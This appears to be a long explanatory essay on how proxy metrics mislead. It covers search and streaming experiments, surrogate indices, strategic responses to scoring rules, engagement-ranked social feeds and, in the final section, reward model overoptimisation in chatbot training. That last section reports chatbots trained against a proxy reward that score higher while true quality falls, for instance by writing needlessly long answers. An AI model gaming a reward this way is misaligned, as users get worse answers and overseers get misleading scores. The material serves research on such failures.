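The total number of searches is the number of users multiplied by sessions per user and searches per session. A session is a burst of activity that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The experimenters choose the number of users in each group, so a change to the product can't affect that factor during the test. More searches per session may mean that people are struggling. Sessions per user is the factor to increase, because satisfied people come back. If someone used to make 20 searches in 10 sessions and now makes 22 in 9, searches are up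 by 10%, but that person is returning less often.

Sessions per user is much harder to move. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* puts the standard deviation of its change across thousands of Bing experiments at about 0.25%, so a 2% rise would be eight standard deviations from the mean and should prompt a search for mistakes. Many real improvements will therefore be too small to detect. *Introduction and Motivation*, a book chapter on online experiments, describes how Bing used an overall score that weighed revenue against sessions per user and other measures of users' experience. Sessions can also mislead, since someone who gives up and tries again an hour later adds a session. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but had no good way to identify a task.

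### Correlation across users and across experiments

Bing's experimenters worked out a better metric by thinking about how people search. Another approach is to check which short-term metrics moved with the goal in past experiments. Companies are often tempted to look at users instead of past experiments, because they have millions of users.

Spotify's long-term goal is often to keep subscribers, and one possible proxy is how many songs they "like". *When Proxy Metrics Break*, a post by Schultzberg on the company's blog, describes teams that raised a proxy by 20% and later found that the long-term metric had barely moved. A team could get this result with likes by making the like button bigger. People who like many songs probably stay longer, because they enjoy the service, but a bigger button doesn't make anyone enjoy it more.

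Here is an invented version. Across users, the correlation with staying subscribed for six months is 0.6 for likes and only 0.4 for days active in the first week. The company also has four old experiments that it followed for six months:

| Change tested | Likes | Days active | Share still subscribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger like button | +20% | 0% | 0.0 points |
| Better recommendations | +4% | +2% | +0.9 points |
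| More notifications | +6% | −1% | −0.5 points |
| Faster app | 0% | +1% | +0.3 points |

Across these experiments, the effect on likes has a correlation of −0.30 with the effect on subscriptions, while the effect on days active has a correlation of 0.99. Likes are better for predicting which users will stay, and days active are better for predicting which changes will make them stay. The company is choosing between changes, so it should use days active. (Four experiments would be far too few in practice.)

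In real experiments, noise can make the effects on the proxy and the goal look more closely related than they are, because both are measured on the same people. If the treatment group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both numbers go up. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with simulated tests in which the true effects have a correlation of only 0.2, the noise has a correlation of 0.7, and the noise has twice the variance of the true effects. The measured effects then have a correlation of about 0.53, most of which comes from noise.

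Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that collecting more experiments of the same size doesn't remove the bias in the naive estimate, because each one adds the same kind of correlated noise. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) shows that this bias can lead a company to prefer a bad proxy to a good one. An easy remedy is to split the users in each experiment at random, then measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the goal in the other. The two halves received the same treatment but have separate noise, so any remaining correlation comes from the true effects.

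Even a proxy with the right relationship to the goal may be too noisy to use. Tripuraneni and colleagues define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its *measured* effect and the *true* effect on the goal, which works out as

quality = *r* / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here *r* is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the goal, "signal" is the variance of the true effect on the proxy across experiments, and "noise" is the variance of the measurement error in a single experiment. A sluggish metric with *r* = 0.9 and eight times as much noise as signal has a quality of 0.30. A responsive metric with *r* = 0.5 and a quarter as much noise as signal has a quality of 0.45, so it is the better of the two. With a hundred times as many users, the noise falls a hundredfold, the qualities become 0.87 and 0.50, and the sluggish metric is better.

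Tripuraneni and colleagues tested this on 307 experiments with a large recommendation system, combining three metrics with weights that depended on the size of the experiment. The combination had a quality of 0.302 on held-out experiments, a modest gain over 0.279 for an earlier way of combining the same metrics and 0.258 for the best single metric.

*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a programme of Netflix tests that aimed to increase plays and used clicks as a more sensitive proxy. With fewer than about 2 million users per group, the best rule used clicks alone. At 5 million it gave clicks 52% of the weight, and at 25 million about 10%. In Chou's simulations, a rule that used only the proxy was more likely to approve a change with no effect on the goal when the test was larger, because larger tests can detect small movements in the proxy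 that are unrelated to the goal.

### The surrogate index

These methods need past experiments with known long-term results, which few organisations have. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to do without them. It combines an experiment that recorded only short-term outcomes with non-experimental historical data that links those outcomes to the long-term one.

An analyst uses the historical data to build a model that predicts the long-term outcome from all the short-term ones. This prediction is the surrogate index. The analyst then calculates it for everyone in the experiment, and the difference between the treated and untreated averages is the estimated long-term effect. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, and in the historical data each extra maths point is associated with £100 more in yearly earnings and each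 extra reading point with £50 more. The estimated effect is 4 × £100 + 2 × £50 = £500 a year.

Athey and colleagues tried this on a Californian job-training programme, using data that followed participants for nine years. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three other sites. Six quarters of short-term outcomes were enough to produce an estimate close to the real effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate.

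The method relies on three assumptions. The groups in the experiment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The short-term outcomes must satisfy Prentice's last criterion, and they must predict the long-term outcome in the same way in both datasets. Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions together have no testable implications when the two datasets are separate. The Riverside test required nine years of follow-up.

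Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives an example of how this can go wrong without any side effects. Suppose a user's short-term score equals their enthusiasm, plus 1 if they have a new feature, and their long-term score equals their short-term score plus their enthusiasm again. The feature adds 1 to the long-term score. In data from before the feature, the short-term score is just enthusiasm, so the long-term score is exactly twice the short-term score, and the index predicts that the feature adds 2. The feature acts entirely through the short-term score, but the prediction is double the true effect because people who scored highly in the past were also enthusiastic.

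Chen also looked for ways to detect such errors. In data from an email campaign with 64,000 customers, the surrogate index was off by about 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A diagnostic test detected the problem in just 11% of random splits of the data, although a similar test did detect it in a dataset of 14 million users. When some people's long-term outcomes are known, Chen recommends using them to correct the predictions, which gives wider intervals that reflect the uncertainty more accurately.

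Using several short-term outcomes makes the assumptions more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that used informative adverts in the past and found that clicks predicted purchases. If it switches to clickbait, clicks will rise but purchases won't. A model that also includes time spent on the website would account for visitors leaving quickly.

### How often proxies mislead

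Stories like the Bing bug spread because they are surprising, so they are poor evidence of how common such failures are. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that changes that help in the short run but harm in the long run are rare, and that published research exaggerates the problem. They named some exceptions, including changes to content quality, pricing experiments, and games that get more money from players and then lose them. They also found it hard to improve on measuring the long-term metric over a short period.

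The evidence from Netflix partly supports them. *PROXIMA* (2026) reports that in 200 tests, conclusions from a 14-day surrogate index agreed with the results after 63 days 95% of the time. But the precision of the index's launch decisions was 79%, so the later results would not have supported about a fifth of the launches it recommended. And 63 days is short for a company that wants to keep subscribers for years. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on longer periods is scarce.

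These figures also describe changes that people mostly made for reasons other than moving the proxy. One expert at the workshop worried that a team might find that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then send everyone a notification every seven days. The old experiments included nothing like this, so a proxy that passed every test on them could still fail.

### When people know the scoring rule

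Moritz Hardt and colleagues modelled this kind of response in *Strategic Classification* (2016). An organisation announces a rule for accepting people, and each person then decides whether to change the features the rule uses, weighing the effort or expense against the benefit of acceptance. One of their examples is the number of books in a family's home, which predicts how well a child does at school. If schools admitted pupils on this basis, parents would buy large numbers of books just to raise the count.

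Suppose a lender wants to accept people with a credit score of at least 600. A loan is worth £400 to each applicant, and tricks that raise the score without making anyone more reliable cost £10 a point. Anyone up to 40 points below the cutoff will pay for them, so a cutoff of 600 lets in everyone from 560 upwards. A lender who expects this can set the cutoff at 640 and get exactly the people it wanted, but those with a true score between 600 and 639 then have to pay for tricks to get a loan they would have got without them at the old cutoff. The correction also fails if costs differ, because applicants who pay only £5 a point can add 80 points and still get in from 560.

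In this model, people's efforts never change whether they deserve the loan. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, covers the wider case in which using a prediction changes the outcome, even if nobody is trying to trick anyone. Suppose a bank charges more interest to borrowers it thinks are risky, and the extra interest makes them more likely to default. Suppose also that the default rate is 10% plus half the rate the bank predicted. The bank starts by charging no extra and sees 10% default. It predicts 10% for the next group and sees 15%, then predicts 15% and sees 17.5%. The predictions settle at 20%, where they are exactly right.

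Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles down like this if people's response to the predictions is weak enough. In the example, each extra point of predicted default must cause less than one extra point of actual default. But retraining can still settle on a bad result. The bank's final model is perfectly accurate on average, yet twice as many borrowers default as when the bank charged no extra interest.

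A scoring rule can also bring about real improvement. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan worked out when it does in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019). In their model, a person has limited effort to divide between activities, some of which the evaluator wants to encourage, and the evaluator sees only the resulting marks. In this version of their classroom example, the figures are invented:

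| One hour spent on | Test marks | Homework marks |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | +3 | +3 |
| Cheating on the test | +5 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | +5 |

Suppose an hour of cheating on a test earns a student 5 marks and an hour of studying earns 3. If only the test counts, a student who wants the highest grade will cheat. If the test and homework count equally, studying earns 6 marks an hour because it raises both scores. Gaming either one earns less because it raises only that score.

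Now suppose cheating and copying get easier, and each earns 7 marks an hour. A student can match an hour of studying with about 26 minutes of cheating and 26 minutes of copying, which leaves eight minutes to spare, so no weighting of the two marks makes studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this. A rule that rewards higher marks can encourage an activity only if no mixture of other activities produces marks at least as good with less effort. When that condition holds, a weighted sum is enough, and a more complicated formula can't encourage anything more.

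A metric keeps working among people who understand it only if the easiest way to raise the score also serves the goal. Searches per user failed this test at Bing because it is easier to make results worse than to make them better. Likes fail it because enlarging the Like button takes less work than improving recommendations. An organisation can add a second measure that the shortcut doesn't affect, or make the shortcut harder, as a school does when it puts an invigilator in the exam room. The easiest way to raise the score can also change. A teacher's grading weights that encouraged studying last year may encourage copying once somebody posts the answers online.

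## Clicks and watch time as measures of what users want

Bing's bug raised searches per user because people had to work harder to find anything. Social media companies rely on user behaviour even more than search engines do. Their systems predict how each user will react to each post and order the posts by those predictions, so misreading behaviour affects nearly everything the user sees.

### How a feed puts posts in order

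Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe the process on one of China's largest short-video platforms. When someone opens the app, the system narrows billions of videos down to several million candidates. It then predicts how that person would react to each one, including how long they would watch and whether they would like or share it. Each prediction gets a weight, and the weighted predictions are added up:

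score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here each *p* is a prediction and each *w* is its weight. The system sorts the videos by score and sends the top 10 to 20 to the user's phone. The predictions come from data, but the company sets the weights to suit its business goals.

The weights can matter more than the accuracy of the predictions. In code that Twitter (now X) published in 2023, a predicted reply counted for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In this invented example, only likes and replies count:

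| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as 1 like | Score if a reply counts as 27 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| An insult from a politician the user dislikes | 2% | 5% | 0.07 | 1.37 |

The insult ranks above the photo once a reply counts for more than 4.5 likes, even if both sets of predictions are perfectly accurate.

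### Why companies treat behaviour as preference

Economists distinguish between *revealed preferences*, which they infer from people's choices, and *stated preferences*, which people report themselves. They have usually trusted revealed preferences more. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) explains that survey answers may not predict what people do, and that the survey itself may influence those answers.

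Behaviour is also much easier to collect than survey answers. A typical user of the Chinese platform receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds. The platform records whether the user watched or swiped past each video, without asking them to fill in a form. Survey answers are so much rarer that companies find them hard to predict and optimise.

### When longer sessions are worth less

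*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. When a guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, the host concludes that the guest loves them and refills the bowl. But the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If it had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

In their model, each user has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a reflective side, "system 2", whose preferences count as the user's real ones. An item in the feed is worth *v* to system 2 on average, and viewing it uses up time worth *W*. After each item, there is a probability *q* that system 2 wants to continue. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But with probability *p*, an item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next one without stopping to think. Kleinberg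 and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". The averages for one visit are

items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *Wp*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit that the user wanted, and the second covers the part after they would have liked to leave. If the expected value is negative, the user stays away altogether. Suppose *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8:

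| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

The platform can see how many items a user views but not their value. Sessions double in length while their value to the user disappears, and then the user abruptly leaves. If the platform had instead found content that held system 2's interest for longer, raising *q* to 0.9 with no moreishness, sessions would also have doubled to 10 items, but their value would have doubled too, to 10. The platform can't distinguish these two cases from session length alone.

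More tempting content is often also better. If each item's value in the example also rises by 0.8 × *p*, the value of a visit climbs from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at about 0.9, while viewing increases throughout. Pushing for longer sessions therefore helps users at first, but becomes over-optimisation once *p* passes 0.5.

The platform in this model wants to help its users but fails because it assumes their behaviour shows what they want. The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. It doesn't show how much real content is like crisps, which can only be learned by asking users.

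### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. At that time the algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed, which roughly shows what people would see if their feeds depended only on whom they chose to follow.

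Participants rated all the tweets in random order. They judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and answered whether they wanted to see tweets like this one. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side. The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
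| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Most of these effects are small, but the extra anger in political tweets is substantial. The researchers had expected the algorithm's tweets to leave people happier and less angry, because companies test whether their algorithms bring users back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

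Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, so engagement was of some use as a metric. It failed on politics, where users wanted the algorithm's choices less than the newest tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, which would usually be taken to mean that they liked it better.

The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This selection contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's. But nearly all the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common. People may have been asking for posts they already agreed with, so approval can also be a misleading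 metric, as it is for chatbots trained on it.

One variation avoided much of this problem by favouring the less hostile tweets when several had the same rating. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. All of these simulations had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so polite posts from political opponents may have been scarce. Nobody used the simulated feeds, so the study can't show whether people would have kept using them or felt better for it.

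### Users' values and X's feed

In September and October 2024, Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and collected their feeds through an extension the users installed. A language model fine-tuned on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the algorithmic "For You" feed.

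They compared each person's own ranking of the values with the rankings in their feeds, using a correlation that runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). For posts by the accounts people followed, the average was 0.302, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. For the values that the algorithm amplified, it was −0.150. The results by party, along with those for the users' own reactions, were:

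| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

In a second, preregistered study, the amplification figure was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037). The evidence for a partisan gap therefore looks stronger than the evidence that X's feed works against everyone's values.

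Epstein and colleagues' proposed explanation is that people, especially Democrats, reply to posts to argue with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but the algorithm weights them heavily, so it could show people more posts to argue with, which would bring more replies. The researchers say this still needs a causal test. The data on users' own reactions are also sparse, with 961 labelled reactions from 149 people. If the 6.8% refers to those reactions, the figures for replies are based on about 65 of them.

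In the study covered by Stanford's article *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, people's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, and only Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. This doesn't support the article's broad claim that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. A mismatch in values is also weaker evidence of a bad feed than a user saying "don't show me this", because someone who ranks caring above security doesn't necessarily want fewer posts about crime.

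404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, whose account supports this explanation. Bier said that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait" (posts that provoke angry reactions). He also said that in July 2026 the company gave predicted replies a 15-fold boost when the post came from a friend, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. He gave no figures on whether users were happier, but the example shows how much a company can change by altering one weight.

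### How a campaign for sleep kept people awake

A feed's choices also determine what data it collects. If it never shows someone cookery videos, it collects no data on whether that person likes them. Luo and colleagues studied what happened when the Chinese video platform briefly interfered with this process for a good cause.

Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos reminding viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a small bonus to these videos' scores for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The bonus applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped once a user had received one of the videos. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, against 2% of the second.

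The group with the bonus used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, and 2.18% more overall. The increase in overall use lasted about six weeks after the campaign ended. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The reminders supplied the missing data, and the system adjusted those people's feeds. Games, anime and sport, which tend to appeal to the same viewers, took up a slightly larger share of recommendations during the campaign and for the next eight weeks. Games, for instance, rose from 3.92% to about 4.07%. The shares of news, books and cars fell.

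The lasting change in recommendations is good evidence that the recommender had adapted, but the rest of the explanation is less certain. Celebrity entertainment itself gained much less than games did. People also watched a larger share of what the system recommended in almost every category, so their own habits may have changed too. The estimates also imply that the bonus nearly doubled late-night use among the people it reached, a startling effect for one video of under thirty seconds.

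Luo and colleagues interpret the extra viewing as a sign that the feed matched people's tastes better. That may be true, but the campaign still failed to achieve its aim. Viewing records can't show whether the people who stayed up watching were glad the next morning that they had.

Feeds may also have lasting effects on users. In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that moving people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*. This may be because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and those accounts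 stay in the feed after the algorithm is turned off. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that this would also have influenced the chronological tweets in their comparison.

### What personalised ranking adds

None of this means that people would be better off without personalised recommendations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people who worked for Netflix, models how two million of its American users chose among about 7,000 films and series. It estimates that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix replaced its recommender with the type it used a decade earlier, by 12% if it recommended whatever was most popular, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random. The current system also leads people to watch a much wider variety of titles than the first two alternatives would.

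They also examined why people are more likely to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them than an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference arises because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already likely to watch them. Another 42% arises because recommendations affect the people who get them more than they would affect the average user. Only 7% comes from the effect a recommendation would have on the average user.

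This suggests that the system helps people find things that suit them, rather than just promoting titles to everyone. The case for treating viewing as a sign of preference is also stronger here than on a short-video feed, because choosing a film usually takes more thought than letting the next clip play. But a well-targeted recommendation could still appeal to system 1, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the value to users.

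Pinterest, where people browse and save images, has looked for behaviour that predicts lasting use. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, studied people who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. People who clicked a lot or skimmed many topics at first seemed more likely to make this change, but they proved less likely to once the engineers adjusted for how many images each person had seen. Even after that adjustment, people who saved images or explored several topics in depth were more likely to become active.

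The engineers added predictions of deeper engagement to the ranking score and tested the changes for several weeks. In one test, the number of "successful sessions" (visits with at least one action such as a save, search or click) rose by 0.36%. Rewarding deeper sessions also raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%.

Another change penalised images that people were likely to open and abandon within a second. The main feed's overall figures improved, but a longer test showed that the average had masked harm to less active users, who were becoming less engaged and less likely to return. A cutoff of half a second worked better for them. With separate cutoffs, both groups used Pinterest more, and people hid and reported fewer images.

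### Why coming back is also a proxy

Companies often treat *retention*, whether users keep coming back, as the goal behind their other metrics. Retention is harder to inflate than clicks, and a service that people hate will eventually lose them. But in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people return whenever they expect a visit to be worth more than nothing. In the first example, a user who gets a value of 5 from each visit and a user who gets 2 both come back, so a platform could remove more than half of the benefit without changing retention.

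The model also assumes that people correctly judge whether a visit is worth their time. Someone who opens an app out of habit may keep returning even if every visit leaves them worse off. Retention can also fall for good reasons, such as when someone uses Pinterest to plan a new kitchen and stops visiting once the kitchen is finished.

The results from Netflix and Pinterest are therefore clear evidence of a benefit to the companies and indirect evidence of a benefit to users. The most direct evidence from Pinterest's users is that they hid and reported fewer images. Companies could ask users what they want more often, and many already do to some extent. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many companies predict users' answers to survey questions about posts and use the predictions in ranking. They also agreed that using these predictions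 can improve retention, so what users say they want needn't conflict with what the company wants.

### Which changes have helped users

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports a 2023 experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually choose with recommendations based on what they would ideally choose. People who got the first kind were more likely to give in to temptation, and they enjoyed the content more. People who got the second kind felt that their time was better spent and that they were better off, and they were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. This is the best direct evidence that a different metric can help users, and it suggests the company could gain too. But enjoyment is also a benefit, and people who intend to come back may not do so.

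In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let users set the weights themselves, with sliders for the same 19 values that the study of X used. The order of the resulting feeds was almost unrelated to the order produced by engagement ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. People could recognise a feed built on one chosen value 72.6% of the time, and one built on several values 61.5% of the time. These results show that the sliders change what people see, but not that the new feeds are better.

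The largest test of alternative rankings lasted six months, around the 2024 US presidential election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Some alternatives promoted posts that people from both parties would value, one also demoted insults and outrage, and another added reliable news. A browser extension rearranged the feeds on people's computers but couldn't change what they saw in phone apps.

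Taken together, the alternative feeds narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. If X had judged the new feeds by time spent alone, it would have concluded that its users preferred them.

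## Training AI models to raise a reward score

A company that trains a chatbot can ask people which of two answers they prefer, but people can compare only a small share of the answers the chatbot produces during training. The company therefore trains a second model, a *reward model*, to predict which answer people would choose, and then trains the chatbot to raise the reward model's score. That score is a proxy metric, and researchers have measured how progress towards the goal changes as a chatbot is trained further to raise the score.

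### From comparisons to a score

People first look at a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Engineers then take a language model and add an output that produces a single number for each answer. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the usual assumption is that

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*a* − *b*)</sup>)

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices more probable, and the adjustment is larger when the model had given a choice a low probability.

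The company can use the scores in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the chatbot writes *n* answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning*, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each update builds on the last, so the final chatbot can differ greatly from the original.

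*KL divergence* measures how far. For each possible answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the answers the new chatbot gives:

KL = Σ new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

If a chatbot used to give two answers equally often and now gives one of them 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.37. If it always gives that answer, the divergence is 0.69. For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is given by ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.4 for the best of 10, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. A *KL budget* is a cap on the KL divergence.

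KL divergence measures how much training has changed a model's outputs, whether or not they have improved. If training made a chatbot answer every English question in French, its KL divergence from the original model would be very large, but its answers would be no more helpful.

### A rise and then a fall

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking human preferences throughout training would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the results. Finally, they optimised a chatbot against each proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

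The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the best-of-*n* curve, the gain begins in proportion to *d*, so quadrupling a small KL divergence roughly doubles the gain. The β term then grows until it cancels the gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

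| KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 |

The peak comes at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the chatbot is no better than it was at the start. Gao and colleagues chose the shape of the best-of-*n* curve using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it still predicted well when they tested it up to 60,000.

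Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Training the proxies on more data also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

A limit on KL divergence that suits one method may not suit another. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for the same gain, and also took longer to lower the gold score. Engineers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to try to prevent that decline. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, though Gao and colleagues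 warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Independent, normally distributed errors would not cause such a fall. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model would learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training would then push the chatbot towards answers longer than any that people had judged. In related experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen chatbots write very long answers where a short one would have been better. The extremal explanation fits Kwa and colleagues' explanation of the same results.

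One remedy is to collect new comparisons during training and build a new reward model from them. If α and β stay the same in every stage and the distances add up, splitting the total distance *d* into *k* stages adds β*d* ln *k* to the gold score under the reinforcement learning curve. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and it must fail at some point because the gold score would otherwise rise without limit as *k* increases.

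Over-optimisation can also happen without a separate reward model. Some methods train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges which answers are better. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation in those tests and may have made it worse.

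### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the curves change with the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They imagine a large stock of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given answer relevant with probability *p*. The company has *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, and its chatbot starts by choosing among relevant answers without regard to reward. They prove that the average gain is at most

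σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

Both halves of the formula come from the mathematics of picking the best of many. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, about 2*pM* of which are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so the best guess for it is the average. At most, the company can therefore find the best of about 2*pM* answers, and the best of *N* normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 ln *N*) above average. The budget sets a similar limit, because moving from a random choice among *N* answers to always giving the best one takes a KL divergence of ln *N*. A budget of *K* therefore allows a choice among roughly *e<sup>K</sup>* answers.

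With *p* = 1, the data sets these limits:

| Comparisons | Budget at which the data becomes the limit | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 | 3.8σ |
| 30,000 | 11.0 | 4.7σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.2σ |
| 3,000,000 | 15.6 | 5.6σ |

A company with 300,000 comparisons that collects another 2.7 million raises its limit by only about 0.4σ. If its budget is 8, the extra data doesn't raise the limit, because the budget already limits the gain to 4σ. The limit from the data also depends on *p*, which reflects how well a comparison made for one prompt carries over to others. If *p* is 0.001, 300,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.6σ.

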